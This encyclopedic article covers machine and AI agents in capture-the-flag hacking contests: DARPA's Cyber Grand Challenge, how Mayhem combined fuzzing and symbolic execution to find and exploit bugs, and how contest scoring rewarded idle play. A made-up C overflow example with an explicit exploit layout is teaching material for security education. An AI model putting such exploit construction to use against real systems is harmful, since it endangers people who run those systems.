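# Autonomous systems against human teams in live hacking competitions

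## Hacking contests and the 2016 all-machine tournament

A capture-the-flag contest, or CTF, is a computer security competition in which teams score by breaking into programs, usually by obtaining a piece of secret data called a flag. The players are normally people. In August 2016, a program called Mayhem became the first machine to play in the final at DEF CON, a yearly hacker conference in Las Vegas, where it competed against fourteen human teams and came last. Since 2025, systems built on language models have also entered human contests, and in some of those they defend a network against people attacking it live.

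Mayhem was a cyber reasoning system, a program that finds, exploits and repairs software flaws without human help. It contained no language model. The newer entrants are AI agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI agent as an AI that can plan towards a goal, work through many steps with uncertain outcomes and act on its surroundings, with little or no human oversight. In a hacking contest, an agent is generally a language model connected to tools such as a command line.

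### Flaws, attacks and repairs

These contests are about vulnerabilities. The US standards agency NIST lists more than a dozen definitions in its glossary entry *vulnerability*, most of which describe a weakness in a system that somebody could exploit or trigger. For example, a program might reserve memory for 64 characters of a user's name but never check the name's length. The missing check is a vulnerability because a longer name would overflow into adjacent memory.

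An exploit is an input, or a small program that produces one, that lets an attacker take advantage of the weakness. Here it would be an overlong name, chosen so that the spilled characters make the program run the attacker's commands or reveal secret data. A patch is a change to the code that corrects the problem, as in NIST's entry *Update*. In the example, it adds the length check. A careless patch can stop the program from doing its job, and contest organizers penalize that.

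In security exercises, a red team is a group with permission to attack an organization the way a real adversary would, and a blue team defends the organization. NIST's entry *Red Team Blue Team Approach* adds a neutral white team, which referees the exercise.

### Three kinds of contest

The simplest format is the fixed-puzzle contest, which players call Jeopardy-style. Organizers post a set of challenges, each hiding a flag, and teams earn points for each one they solve. Teams work against the puzzle writers and compete with each other only on score, without attacking one another. Legitimate Business Syndicate ran DEF CON's 2016 contest and used this format for its qualifying round. In *2016 DEF CON CTF Final Scores* (2016) and other posts on the same blog, the group explained that the format is so common because the challenges are mostly independent, scoring is simple addition with ties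 broken by time, and an online game can take in a thousand teams.

In an attack-defense contest, every team runs the same flawed programs, repairs its own copies and attacks the other teams' copies. ENOWARS's *Playing a CTF*, a players' guide to one such contest, describes a typical arrangement. Each team receives an identical virtual machine with several services on it, and normally has an hour to study them before the network opens. The organizers' server then plants a new flag in each service every few minutes, using only the service's ordinary functions, and later retrieves it with a token that no rival has, so rivals have to break in to get it. Teams earn attack points for stealing flags and defense points for keeping their own safe, and a third score depends on whether the organizers' server can still find its flags.

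That third score rests on the service check, an automatic test that a program still does its normal work. Legitimate Business Syndicate pointed out that a program that is offline cannot process a malicious request. Without the check, a team could protect itself by switching everything off, and if every team did so, there would be nothing left to attack. ENOWARS also disguises where traffic comes from, so that a defender cannot tell the organizers' server from a rival by its address. Otherwise, a team could respond only to the organizers' server and ignore everyone else.

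The point values in *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025), a set of tests for AI agents, illustrate the trade-off. A service earns 13 points each round it passes its check and loses 5 each round it is down or degraded. Capturing an ordinary user's flag earns the attacker 100 points. A team that takes a service offline therefore ends each round 18 points worse off than if the service had passed, and after six rounds it has given up more than the rival would have gained from the theft.

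AI agents have run into the same problem. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) staged 23 fifteen-minute matches between two teams of agents on Hack The Box, a platform for hacking practice. Each team had one agent attacking and one defending, all running the language model Claude Sonnet 4. The defending agent patched at least one vulnerability in 54.3% of the 46 team performances, but in only 23.9% did it do so while the machine stayed fully available. Part of that drop comes from teams that broke something unrelated to the patch, such as the remote login settings. Still, only 3 of the 11 matches that produced a winner were won by capturing flags, and availability points decided the other 8. The model dates from 2025 and newer ones may do much better, but any defender, human or machine, still gains little from a patch that breaks the service.

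In a network-defense contest, the teams only defend. The main example is the Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition (CCDC). CIAS, the security center at the University of Texas at San Antonio that started the competition, says it began with a regional event in April 2005. Under NCCDC's *Rules and Requirements* (2025), a blue team of up to eight students takes over a network, and a red team of professional penetration testers supplied by the organizers tries to break in. A blue team that attacks anything outside its own network is disqualified immediately. Teams earn points by keeping services running and by completing injects, which are business tasks assigned during the event. They lose points when the red team breaks in, but can win some back with a good incident report.

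The weights can differ between events. In NECCDL's contests, services and injects each make up half of the points a team can earn, and red team activity can take away up to 50%. So half of the available points don't directly depend on stopping an intruder. A system like Mayhem, built to analyze compiled programs, would have had little to work with in such a contest, while a language model that writes decent reports might do fairly well on the injects.

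### The Cyber Grand Challenge

Mayhem came out of a contest that the US military's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) set up for machines alone. The agency objected that people still found and fixed software flaws by hand. DARPA (2016) cited estimates that a flaw went unrepaired for ten months on average, and gave the example of Heartbleed, a bug that was in widely used software for almost two and a half years before anyone found it and circulated a fix. An attacker needs only one such flaw. DARPA's *CGC*, the agency's page on the program, describes the aim as automatic defensive systems that can reason about flaws, write patches and install them on a network in real time.

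The program manager, Mike Walker, launched the Cyber Grand Challenge in 2013, and more than a hundred teams signed up. On 3 June 2015, 28 teams competed in a 24-hour qualifier. Legitimate Business Syndicate reported that the teams found flaws in more than 99 of the 131 challenge binaries, compiled programs with planted flaws and no source code provided. The systems also had to patch the programs, and DARPA graded the patches on running time, memory use and size. The qualifier resembled a fixed-puzzle contest because the machines worked only on the organizers' programs, never on one another's.

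Seven teams reached the final in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016, and this time the machines faced each other. They attacked their rivals' copies of the programs and could study their rivals' patches. An air gap cut the seven computers off from the outside world. Tom Geller reported in Communications of the ACM that the only data link was a robot that carried Blu-ray discs across the gap, and that the builders sat in a lounge beside the stage, unable to intervene. According to the times in Lunge Technology's archive of the event, *Cyber Grand Challenge*, the machines played 96 rounds in a little over nine hours, an average of less than six minutes per round.

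| System | Builders | Final score | Prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayhem | ForAllSecure, a Pittsburgh company with roots at Carnegie Mellon University | 270,042 | $2 million |
| Xandra | TECHx: the company GrammaTech and the University of Virginia | 262,036 | $1 million |
| Mechanical Phish | Shellphish, from the University of California, Santa Barbara | 254,452 | $750,000 |
| Rubeus | Deep Red, engineers from the defense contractor Raytheon | outside the top three | none |
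| Galactica | CodeJitsu: Berkeley, Syracuse University and the startup Cyberhaven | outside the top three | none |
| Jima | CSDS, two people at the University of Idaho | outside the top three | none |
| Crspy | disekt, from the University of Georgia | outside the top three | none |

Mayhem won, even though it had trouble keeping its programs available partway through. It beat Xandra by about 3%, and less than 11% separated first place from last. Availability multiplied the score, so a machine that hacked very well but let its services fail could lose to a weaker one that kept them running.

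Some of the hacking was still impressive. The organizers had planted a version of a notorious flaw in the mail program Sendmail, and researchers had published papers on why automatic tools kept missing it. One of the seven machines found the flaw and proved that it was there. Walker said in DARPA's *“Mayhem” Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016) that the event had given proof of principle for cyber defense at machine speed, and he compared it with the Wright brothers' first flight, which was also short. He told Communications of the ACM that it was also like the all-machine chess tournament of 1970. Chess programs competed against each other long before one could beat the best humans, and he hoped that hacking machines would progress the same way.

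### The teams waiting at DEF CON

Mayhem had less than a day between the two contests. The DEF CON organizers had announced a year earlier that they would let the winning machine into their 2016 final, and had rebuilt their game around DARPA's format to make that possible. They formally invited Mayhem on the morning of 5 August, and play began the same day. "Any finish for the machine save last place would be shocking," Walker said in a DARPA statement. But he planned to watch the first few minutes closely because he thought automation might have an edge there.

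Walker called this final the most competitive hacking contest on Earth, and *Carnegie Mellon Wins Third "World Series of Hacking" in Four Years* (Tkacik, 2016) compares it to the World Series. Neither source was neutral, since DARPA was promoting its own program and Carnegie Mellon was announcing its own team's victory. How the organizers chose the teams is better evidence of how competitive the final was.

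Six of the fourteen human places in 2016 went to teams that had qualified through the previous DEF CON final and five other contests around the world. Two more contests were supposed to supply a team each, but their winners already had places, and Legitimate Business Syndicate turned down the runners-up because scores dropped sharply after first place. The remaining eight places went to an open online qualifier in May. CTFtime, a website that tracks these competitions, lists 276 teams on the qualifier's scoreboard. The Plaid Parliament of Pwning (PPP), Carnegie Mellon's team, finished first, solving every available challenge with almost six hours to spare. It had already won the DEF CON final in 2013 and 2014.

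The final has kept this standing. Order of the Overflow's *DEF CON CTF 2021 QUALS* (2021) describes much the same way of choosing finalists, with places for winners of other major contests, the reigning champion and teams from an open qualifier. Human teams have, if anything, grown stronger, because they now merge. Georgia Tech reported that Blue Water, the winner in August 2026, drew its players from six separate groups, and that such mergers are common.

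Mayhem's builders had a good idea of how strong the human teams would be. David Brumley, who led ForAllSecure, was also the faculty mentor of PPP, one of the favorites. In *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* (2018), Brumley cited as an example of the opposition a hacker known as Loki, who played for the team DEFKOR and whom he considered the best in the world. At a contest earlier in 2016, Loki had broken into fully updated versions of Chrome, Edge and Safari over two days and earned $145,000. Shellphish, whose machine had just taken third place in DARPA's final, also had a human team competing.

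Mayhem finished last, but in a very select field. Reports of such placements often leave out how strong the field was. The press release for the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, carried by AAP, cited an agent that had "placed in the top 5% of teams in a major cybersecurity competition" as evidence of what AI can now do. In the 2016 DEF CON qualifier, a team called dcua also finished in the top 5%, thirteenth out of 276, and did not reach the final in which Mayhem came last. Mayhem did not have to play in that qualifier, however, because it had earned its place in the final by beating six other machines.

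Machines can be measured without human rivals. DARPA reported that the systems in the 2025 final of its successor tournament, the AI Cyber Challenge, found 86% of the planted vulnerabilities and patched 68% of those they found. These figures measure how much of a known task the machines completed, but not whether a good human team would have completed more. A contest against people should help answer that question, but the result is usually reported only as a rank, and it is unclear how much a rank reveals about the machine or the people it played.

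## How Mayhem found, exploited and repaired flaws

Mayhem worked on compiled programs, which contain only the instructions a processor runs. It searched for inputs that made a program fail, identified the failures an attacker could use, and built attacks from them. It also rewrote its own copy of the program to make it safer and chose what to submit in each round.

Mayhem grew out of research at Carnegie Mellon. *Unleashing MAYHEM on Binary Code*, a 2012 paper by Cha, Avgerinos and colleagues, describes an early version. ForAllSecure later spent two years extending the system for DARPA's tournament, so the paper explains its core but not everything that ran in Las Vegas.

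### Guessing and solving

Mayhem searched for flaws using fuzzing and symbolic execution. Fuzzing means running a program repeatedly on random or slightly altered inputs and watching for crashes. It is fast and requires no understanding of the program. Symbolic execution treats the input as a set of unknowns. It follows the program's instructions, records the conditions each decision in the code places on the unknowns, and solves those conditions to find an input that reaches a chosen point in the program. One of Mayhem's developers, speaking on ForAllSecure's *The Hacker Mind Podcast*, compared fuzzing to guessing an answer quickly and symbolic execution to solving the equation.

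A made-up function in the language C shows the difference:

```c
int greet(void) {
    unsigned int code;
    unsigned char len;
    char name[64];

    read_input(&code, 4);
    read_input(&len, 1);
    if (3 * code + 7 != 1000000) return 0;
    if (len > 100) return 0;        /* should be 64 */
    read_input(name, len);
    return 1;
}
```

The function reads a four-byte number, then a one-byte length, then a name of that length. The programmer reserved 64 bytes for the name but wrote 100 in the length check. The arithmetic test on the line above represents the checksums and format markers that real programs check before accepting a message.

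In this example, two four-byte values sit directly after the name in memory. One is a saved copy of a register (a storage slot inside the processor). The other is the return address, which tells the processor where to continue when the function ends. A name of 72 bytes or more overwrites both.

A fuzzer that tries random inputs must first pass the arithmetic test, and only one of the 4,294,967,296 possible four-byte numbers does. Then only 29 of the 256 possible lengths, 72 to 100, overwrite both values, so each attempt has about one chance in 38 billion of succeeding. At a thousand attempts a second, the fuzzer would need more than a year on average, and the machine final lasted about nine hours. More computers would help, but a second test of the same kind would multiply the work by another four billion. The fuzzer also cannot approach the answer gradually, because a number that is off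 by one fails the test in the same way as a number that is off by a million.

Symbolic execution gets there almost at once. Call the four-byte number *c* and the length *n*. At each `if`, the symbolic executor splits in two and follows both branches, adding the condition to its notes on one branch and the opposite condition on the other. On the branch that reaches the last `read_input`, the notes contain:

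3*c* + 7 = 1,000,000 and *n* ≤ 100

Cha and colleagues call this the path formula. Mayhem passed such formulas to a solver, a program that either finds values satisfying all the conditions or shows that none exist. Here the solver returns *c* = 333,331 and some permitted length, such as 10. (Four-byte arithmetic wraps around when numbers get too large, but this equation still has only one solution.)

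That input reaches the flawed line but does no harm. To attack, Mayhem added further conditions, which Cha and colleagues call the exploitability formula. In the example, the attacker chooses a value R and an address T. Then *n* must be at least 72, bytes 65 to 68 of the name must equal R, and bytes 69 to 72 must equal T. One solution is the number 333,331, the length 72, and a name made of 64 bytes of filler followed by R and T. When the function ends, the processor loads R into the register and jumps to T.

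### Why Mayhem needed both

Symbolic execution has a serious weakness called path explosion. Every `if` can double the number of paths, so forty independent ones can produce more than a trillion. Loops make this worse because each pass can add another split. Working exploits are often hundreds or thousands of bytes long, so a loop that reads one byte at a time may make that many passes.

Much of the 2012 paper describes how Mayhem coped with this problem. Mayhem gave priority to paths that reached new code, and the highest priority to paths on which the input could influence which instruction the processor ran next. It also ran most instructions normally and used symbolic execution only on blocks of code that handled input. More than 95% of instructions in the sample programs never touched the input, and this made the analysis about eight times faster.

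Mayhem also had to limit its memory use, because large programs have too many paths to hold in memory at once. Handling one path at a time and saving the others to disk was much slower. When Cha and colleagues explored every path through `echo`, a small command that prints its arguments, with six bytes of unknown input, it took about 25 seconds with all the paths in memory and 1,400 seconds with one path at a time. Mayhem therefore kept paths in memory until it reached a limit, saved the rest as checkpoints, and came back to them later.

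The 2012 system produced working exploits for vulnerabilities in 29 programs. Two of the vulnerabilities were previously unknown. The fastest exploit took about two seconds and the slowest nearly four hours. However, on harder targets, the symbolic executor depended on someone else having already found a crash. For 10 of the 29 programs, the researchers gave Mayhem part or all of an input that already crashed the program. In a follow-up test on six programs, removing a single character from such an input sometimes made Mayhem miss the flaw within the time limit.

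By 2016, ForAllSecure had added a fuzzer called Murphy, which exchanged inputs with the symbolic executor through a shared database. Defense One's *Artificial Intelligence Just Changed the Future of Information Security* (2016) quotes the team as saying that Murphy found shallow bugs quickly but failed on complex cases, while the symbolic executor could go deep but was not always fast enough to explore every path.

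In the example above, the symbolic executor would add its harmless input (the number 333,331 and the length 10) to the database, and Murphy would start altering it. If Murphy changed only the length byte, about one value in nine would overwrite both the register and the return address, so Murphy would probably find the flaw in well under a second.

Murphy would get the credit for that discovery, so the builders' statistics may understate the role of symbolic execution. Brumley reported that fuzzing found 67% of Mayhem's bugs in the contest and symbolic execution 33%, but he added that the symbolic executor had often led the fuzzer to the right part of the code. Fuzzing alone would presumably have found fewer than 67% of the bugs.

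### From a crash to a proof

Most crashes are useless to an attacker. Brumley described an earlier survey in which Mayhem examined 37,391 programs from Debian, a version of the Linux operating system. It produced 2.6 million crashes from 13,875 distinct bugs, or nearly 190 crashes per bug. It produced just 250 exploits that opened a command line, so fewer than 2% of the bugs led to one.

Mayhem therefore had to sort the crashes it found and work out which ones it could develop further. A crash means that the program's memory is not in the state its code assumes. Mayhem also searched the surrounding code, because Brumley reasoned that where there is one bug, there is probably another nearby.

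In DARPA's qualifier, crashing a program was enough. The final required a proof of vulnerability, an input the referee could test to confirm that an attacker could take over the program or make it leak memory. To prove a takeover, a machine had to control the instruction pointer, which holds the address of the next instruction, and one other register. The 72-byte name in the example controls both. Brumley said in ForAllSecure's *Open Source Security Podcast EP. 151* (2019) that a machine had to show it could gain control of a rival's processor but did not have to run any attack code there. This made the game safer to run and somewhat easier than real hacking, where an attacker also has to do something useful after getting in.

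### When to leave a flaw alone

Mayhem repaired programs in two ways, both by rewriting the compiled file directly. The first, hardening, adds general protections that don't require knowledge of a particular bug. One is a stack canary, a secret value placed between a buffer and the return address. An overlong name would overwrite the canary on its way to the return address, and the program would detect the change and stop before using that address. The second method adds a safety check where Mayhem found a specific bug. In the example, the ideal repair is to change 100 to 64.

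A repair could break the program or slow it down, so Mayhem generated its own regression tests by running inputs through the original program and recording the correct results. It then ran the tests on several patched versions and compared their results, speed and memory use. TechBeacon reported that the team called Mayhem's defensive component Major Tom, and that another component, Captain Crunch, estimated scores.

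Even a patch that worked could lower a team's score. Alex Rebert, who led the team, said on the podcast that installing a patch took the program offline for the next round, and that a program more than 5% slower than the original began to lose points. In *the only winning move*, the blogger fuzyll (2016) reconstructed the scoring from DARPA's published data. Each round, an unpatched program earned 200 points if nobody could break into it, 100 if somebody could, and nothing if it was offline.

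Installing even a perfect patch lost Mayhem a round's points. After that, the patch saved 100 points in each round in which a rival would have broken in. It therefore raised Mayhem's total score only if rivals would otherwise have broken in during more than two rounds, including the round spent offline. If nobody was going to attack, patching lost 200 points. A slower patch was worthwhile only if there would have been even more attacks.

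Mayhem had only indirect evidence of what its rivals would do. If it found a bug within seconds, other machines probably would too, so patching made sense. The organizers also told each machine when one of its programs crashed, which suggested that a rival had found a bug, though not necessarily one it could exploit. Rebert's team guessed that some machines would patch after any crash, so they had Mayhem send its rivals inputs that caused crashes it could not exploit, hoping the rivals would waste a round on a patch.

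Rebert recalled that rivals exploited fewer than half of the programs, and that one team, which he did not name, patched everything and did badly. TechBeacon reported that Rubeus, Raytheon's machine, started well but fell to fourth because its patching damaged performance. In fuzyll's data, Rubeus earned more than 3,000 points in several early rounds but only 744 in round 27, when an idle machine would have earned 2,800.

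ForAllSecure never built a tool to analyze rivals' patches, which left a gap in Mayhem's defense. The team considered those patches as untrustworthy as its own, which it had planned to booby-trap. Competitors were allowed to study each other's patches, and ForAllSecure's would have attacked any machine that ran them in a common emulator. The team removed the trap the day before the contest, after DARPA clarified that the rules forbade it.

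### The stall

Mayhem played very well for the first 38 of the 96 rounds. By fuzyll's figures, it had 110,327 points by then, 8,829 more than Xandra, the eventual runner-up, and 11,927 more than a machine that did nothing would have had.

Mayhem then stopped submitting anything, which its builders noticed from the network traffic records that the organizers sent them. It was supposed to send something every round, even if only a fake attack to confuse its rivals, and its hardware was still drawing plenty of power. The team asked DARPA to let them reboot it. Officials paused the game and checked the equipment and the game software, but they found no fault in either and refused. In Walker's words, "mayhem had simply stopped playing the game," and the rules on autonomy meant that nobody could step in.

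The builders never established the cause, because they had not kept detailed logs. DARPA officials told them that Mayhem had been sending updates for rounds that were already over, such as round 58 when the game had reached round 60, and the game's software rejected them. The team's best guess is that Mayhem received data faster than it could process them and fell further behind as the game went on. A failing disk in its main database may have started this. One developer suspected a fault that appeared only after many hours, since the team had never run a test as long as the contest. Mayhem seemed to recover near the end, but it was probably still slow. Some programs stayed in play so long that even submissions ten rounds late were valid.

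TechBeacon suggested that Mayhem might have gone quiet on purpose, having calculated that any action was too risky. The builders' account rules this out.

Defense One put the stall at about half the contest, while fuzyll put it at the last 30 or so rounds. fuzyll's table fits the longer estimate, since Mayhem's score stays within 100 points of an idle machine's from the 39th round onward. The table also shows small deductions until about round 70, of the kind a slightly slow patch would cause, so some of Mayhem's earlier repairs may still have been in place.

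Mayhem won anyway because doing nothing had become a good strategy. In round 20, competitors had working attacks on 6 of the 15 programs in play. From round 39 on, that number never rose above 4 and was often 1. With so few attacks to stop, most patches lost a team more points than they saved, and Mayhem was no longer installing any. Xandra kept playing but gained only 823 points on Mayhem over the last 58 rounds.

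fuzyll calculated that a machine that did nothing from start to finish would have scored 258,500 and taken third place. This may be too generous. Some attacks could have failed against every real machine only because all of them had patched, and those attacks would have worked on an idle one. Still, Mayhem finished just 11,542 points above that idle score, and it had earned the whole margin before the 39th round. Its victory rested on about 40% of the contest, in which it really did outplay the other machines, and on a scoring system that barely punished it for breaking down.

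### What Mayhem could not do

Mayhem could find only the kinds of flaw that people had programmed it to recognize. The 2012 version checked whether input could control the instruction pointer or reach a format string, a template that tells a printing function what to do and that an attacker can abuse to write to memory. By 2016 the system could also prove that a program leaked memory, but it still looked mainly for memory-handling errors. It would have missed a flaw that let anyone log in with an empty password, because that doesn't make a program crash. Brumley gave the example of timing attacks, in which a program's response time reveals a secret. Humans can invent a new class of attack like this, but Mayhem could search for it only after someone had programmed the rule.

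The contest also left out much of the complexity of real computers. DARPA wrote a simplified operating system for it, closely related to Linux. This kept teams from winning with existing tools and let them work on the analysis instead of the quirks of a full operating system. Those quirks are a major obstacle for symbolic execution, which needs a model of every request a program can make to the operating system. The 2012 version of Mayhem had models for about 30 Linux system calls and 12 Windows library functions, and it could not handle programs whose parts run at the same time and interact. In 2019, Brumley said the company had been adapting the contest technology to real operating systems and programs since about 2017. Mayhem's win is therefore weak evidence of how it would have performed against something like a modern web browser.

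Mayhem also could not check whether the data it received was correct. In another episode of ForAllSecure's *The Hacker Mind Podcast*, Rebert said that his team had not designed it to look for errors in the game itself, and at DEF CON the next day the traffic records had sender and receiver reversed. The stall may have involved a similar limitation. If the backlog theory is right, Mayhem kept sending late answers for hours while the game rejected them, whereas its builders could tell within a few rounds that something was badly wrong.

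DARPA described Mayhem as artificial intelligence, but Brumley wrote in ForAllSecure's *Mayhem Moves To Production With The Department Of Defense* that he preferred the word "autonomous". An agent built on a language model has different strengths from Mayhem's. It can read code, documentation and error messages as text, so it might find a missing password check or detect that two columns of addresses are swapped without anyone having written a rule for either. But its report that a program is vulnerable may be wrong, so it needs testing, whereas a solution to Mayhem's exploitability formula was a working exploit provided that Mayhem's model of the program was accurate. An agent can also run a fuzzer or a solver as a tool, and so get some of Mayhem's precision.

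## How the 2016 DEF CON final was changed so that a machine could play

ForAllSecure had built Mayhem for the programs and rules of DARPA's tournament, so it could not have played an ordinary DEF CON final. The organizers, Legitimate Business Syndicate, liked to surprise players with unfamiliar technology. *Lessons Learned from Five Years of Building Capture the Flag* (Genovese, 2018), written by one of them, lists a 2014 challenge that ran on special hardware with its own radio network, and calls 2015 the year of single-board computers. For 2016, the organizers gave up that variety and adopted almost the whole format of DARPA's tournament, including the interface through which a machine submits its work.

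### DECREE

Every program in the final ran on DECREE (the DARPA Experimental Cyber Research Evaluation Environment), the simplified operating system from the tournament. A DECREE program can ask the operating system to do only seven things: end the program, send data, receive data, wait for data, reserve memory, release memory and supply random numbers. Linux offers more than 300 such requests, known as system calls, and modeling them all for symbolic execution would have been tedious, as Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues (2018) point out in *Mechanical Phish*.

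A DECREE program also can't open files, and it keeps no data between connections because the system starts a fresh copy for each one. Legitimate Business Syndicate explained that a program given the same starting conditions and input executes the same instructions and accesses the same memory every time. An attack that Mayhem worked out on its own computers therefore had a good chance of working on the referee's. On an ordinary server, the same attack might fail because of a leftover file or something an earlier visitor did.

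### Uploading to the referee

In earlier finals, each team had an account on the server that ran its programs. Some teams used that access for what the organizers called "superman" defenses. Legitimate Business Syndicate's *Finals* (2017) gives the example of teams that wrapped a program so that it could no longer read the flag from disk. This stopped thefts without fixing the program's flaw, but the organizers wanted the contest to be about understanding programs.

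In 2016, teams had no server of their own. Legitimate Business Syndicate (2016) announced that teams would upload patched programs, firewall rules and proofs of vulnerability to the scoring system, which would install the patches and run the attacks.

There were no flag files to steal, so the tournament's proofs of vulnerability replaced them. For a memory leak, the rules required four consecutive bytes from a special page of memory. *House Rules* (Price, Zhivich and colleagues, 2018) describes how the referee filled that page with new pseudorandom data each time a program started, so an attacker could not reuse an old answer. A random guess had about one chance in four billion of matching any particular four bytes, although one machine that submitted random guesses did get one right.

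The firewall filtered incoming traffic by the team's rules and sent the team a copy of everything that reached its programs, including service checks and attacks. A team could therefore study an attack that had just succeeded against it and reuse it on others. In the tournament, the machines hardly used the filters. DARPA lowered a team's score for the delay its filters caused, and some builders did not trust themselves to predict that delay.

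Teams could still interfere with each other even though the referee handled everything. The tournament's rules capped attacks at ten per round against each rival's copy of a program, so nobody could flood a rival with traffic. But one machine sent attacks that scored and then went into an endless loop, using processor time that the victim's other programs needed. Price and colleagues called this a clever hack, though they did not measure whether it changed anyone's score.

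### Public patches

As soon as a team put a patch or a firewall rule into play, every other team could download it. DARPA called this consensus evaluation. A defense was meant to work even when attackers could read it, since real attackers also analyze patches. Legitimate Business Syndicate told teams they could study the Plaid Parliament of Pwning's patches or use them.

This created a lot of extra work. With fifteen teams and a dozen programs, even one patch per team for each program makes 180 versions. Eyre, a PPP player, told ForAllSecure's podcast that her team had to track everyone's patches to know which attack to send to whom.

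Copying was also risky because a team could hide a back door in its patch and attack anyone who used it. Price and colleagues learned that several tournament teams had done this, although no rival machine copied those patches. One team's patches contained a decoy flaw that was easy to find but unreachable on the contest hardware, and several rivals wasted attacks on it. At DEF CON, people did copy patches, including some of Mayhem's. Genovese recalled a player who asked why his team was losing points when it was running the same programs as the winning team. The answer was that somebody was attacking them. Genovese did not mention a back door, but one would explain the complaint.

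### From round 16 to round 22

Legitimate Business Syndicate explained the timing with three imaginary teams. ShadyTel attacks Milliways, and a third team, the Psychoholics, benefits from the repair.

| Round | What the teams do | What happens to Milliways's program |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | ShadyTel uploads an attack on Milliways. It is unreliable, so ShadyTel asks for ten attempts per round. | It runs normally. |
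| 17 to 20 | Milliways notices the attack in its traffic, confirms the flaw and uploads a patch in round 20. | The referee runs the attack ten times a round, mixed in with service checks. |
| 21 | ShadyTel and the Psychoholics download the patch. | It fails every service check, and every attack on it fails too. |
| 22 | The Psychoholics decide to use Milliways's patch. | The patched version runs and passes its checks. |

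The Psychoholics are already working on their own repair, but they prefer Milliways's because it is smaller and faster and uses less memory, all of which count toward the score. If they upload it in round 22, they are offline in round 23 and back in round 24.

These delays match the ones in DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2016). An attack starts one round after the upload, but a patch takes two, so the attacker always has a head start. Even if Milliways had uploaded a patch immediately, in round 17, it would have been exposed that round and offline in round 18.

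### The scoring formula

DARPA's specification for the machine final gives each team a score for each program in each round:

score = 100 × availability × security × evaluation

**Availability** runs from 0 to 1. It is the lower of two scores, one for how many service checks the program passes and one for how efficiently it runs. The efficiency score starts to fall when a patch adds more than 5% to running time or memory use, or more than 20% to file size.

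**Security** is 2 if no rival proved a vulnerability in the team's copy during the round, and 1 if at least one rival did.

**Evaluation** is 1 + *x*/(*N* − 1), where *N* is the number of teams and *x* is the number of rivals whose copies the team broke into. It ranges from 1 (no rivals) to 2 (every rival).

A team's total score is the sum of its scores across all programs and rounds. Price and colleagues designed the formula to multiply the three parts so that no team could win by being good at only one.

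Suppose the three imaginary teams are the only ones in the game, with one program to defend. The Psychoholics leave theirs alone, nobody attacks it, and Milliways's patch works perfectly. The scores are:

| Round | ShadyTel | Milliways | Psychoholics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 100 × 1 × 2 × 1.5 = 300 | 100 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 100 | 100 × 1 × 2 × 1 = 200 |
| 21 | 100 × 1 × 2 × 1 = 200 | 100 × 0 × 2 × 1 = 0 | 100 × 1 × 2 × 1 = 200 |
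| 22 | 100 × 1 × 2 × 1 = 200 | 100 × 1 × 2 × 1 = 200 | 100 × 1 × 2 × 1 = 200 |

Milliways scores 600 points from round 17 through round 22. It would have scored 900 if it had uploaded the same patch in round 17, so it lost 300 points by waiting three rounds. A fast machine should do well in this situation, provided it can produce the right patch.

Breaking into a single rival also earns fewer points when more teams compete. Among the seven machines, breaking into one rival's copy of a program added about 33 points to an otherwise perfect score of 200. With fifteen teams, it would add only about 14. The victim still loses half its points for that program, whether one rival breaks in or fourteen do. So in a large field, one successful attack hurts the victim far more than it helps the attacker, and an attack earns many points only if it works on most of the other teams.

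### Did DEF CON use the same formula?

The final probably used the machine tournament's scoring system, at least in outline. Legitimate Business Syndicate announced "the same game format" and said it would grade security, availability and efficiency. But it gave no formula in the announcement, writing only that after a successful attack ShadyTel "gets offense points and Milliways loses them," which could describe several scoring systems.

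Some indirect evidence suggests that the 2016 final used the tournament's scoring formula. The organizers promised every team the tournament's interface, and Mayhem used its estimates of the score to decide what to submit, so a different formula would have undermined those decisions. Legitimate Business Syndicate later described its own scoring system, based on stolen flags, as the one for 2015 and 2017. It also used different scoreboard software in 2016 than in all its other years.

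Tyler, PPP's captain, had also worked on Mayhem for two years. He told ForAllSecure's podcast that DARPA's organizers were so worried about leaks that the DEF CON organizers had to build a separate system to the same specification. The two systems did not match in every respect, but exactly how they differed is uncertain. The penalty for slow patches may be one difference, because DARPA kept the exact penalty secret from the tournament teams. The answer is in the DEF CON game engine's source code, which the organizers promised to release after the event.

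### What doing nothing was worth

Under the tournament's formula, a team that never submits anything still earns 200 points per program each round, or 100 if a rival breaks in. The maximum is 400, which a team earns only if it breaks into every rival's copy while keeping its own safe. An idle team therefore always finishes with at least a quarter of the winner's total. Its share can be much higher, because an idle team earns the maximum score of 200 for any program that nobody can break into.

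Price and colleagues reported that the machines in the tournament broke into only 20 of the 82 programs. For the other 62, no strategy could beat doing nothing. By fuzyll's calculation, a machine that did nothing throughout would have scored almost 96% of Mayhem's winning total, while Mayhem itself reached 47% of the 568,800 that a perfect player would have scored.

DARPA's qualifier did not have this problem, because an idle system scored zero. DARPA had its own attack for every planted flaw, and a system that blocked none of the attacks on a program got nothing for that program. Price and colleagues dropped those attacks from the final because they would probably stop working once the machines started patching. They later thought keeping the attacks might have given the machines a stronger incentive to defend. fuzyll defended the design, arguing that a high idle score reflected how hard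 the problem was and how incomplete the machines were. That seems right about the machines, but it doesn't make the totals more informative, since a machine got the same 200 points for an excellent patch as for a program that nobody knew how to attack.

Human teams are better attackers, so an idle team at DEF CON would more often have earned 100 points for a program instead of 200. If the scoring formula was the same, PPP's winning total of 113,555 implies that an idle team would have scored at least 28,400. The true figure could be much higher, and the final scores alone don't show whether an idle team would have finished above or below Mayhem.

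The organizers' usual system was harsher. In 2015 and 2017, each team's copy of a program started with a stock of virtual flags. A team lost flags to its rivals when they broke into its copy or when it failed a service check. Staying online protected a team's flags but didn't earn it new points every round, so a team that couldn't defend itself could keep losing flags. The 2016 format gave every team a steady supply of points, which helped weak teams and narrowed the gaps in the final table.

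### Who gained from the change

The format let Mayhem play at all, because the operating system, the accepted kinds of proof and the order of events in a round were known in advance. It also removed many of the surprises that humans normally handle better than machines. Ned, who worked on Mayhem and played for PPP, said on the podcast that the format had taken out much of the usual randomness. He liked the change because the problems were cleanly presented.

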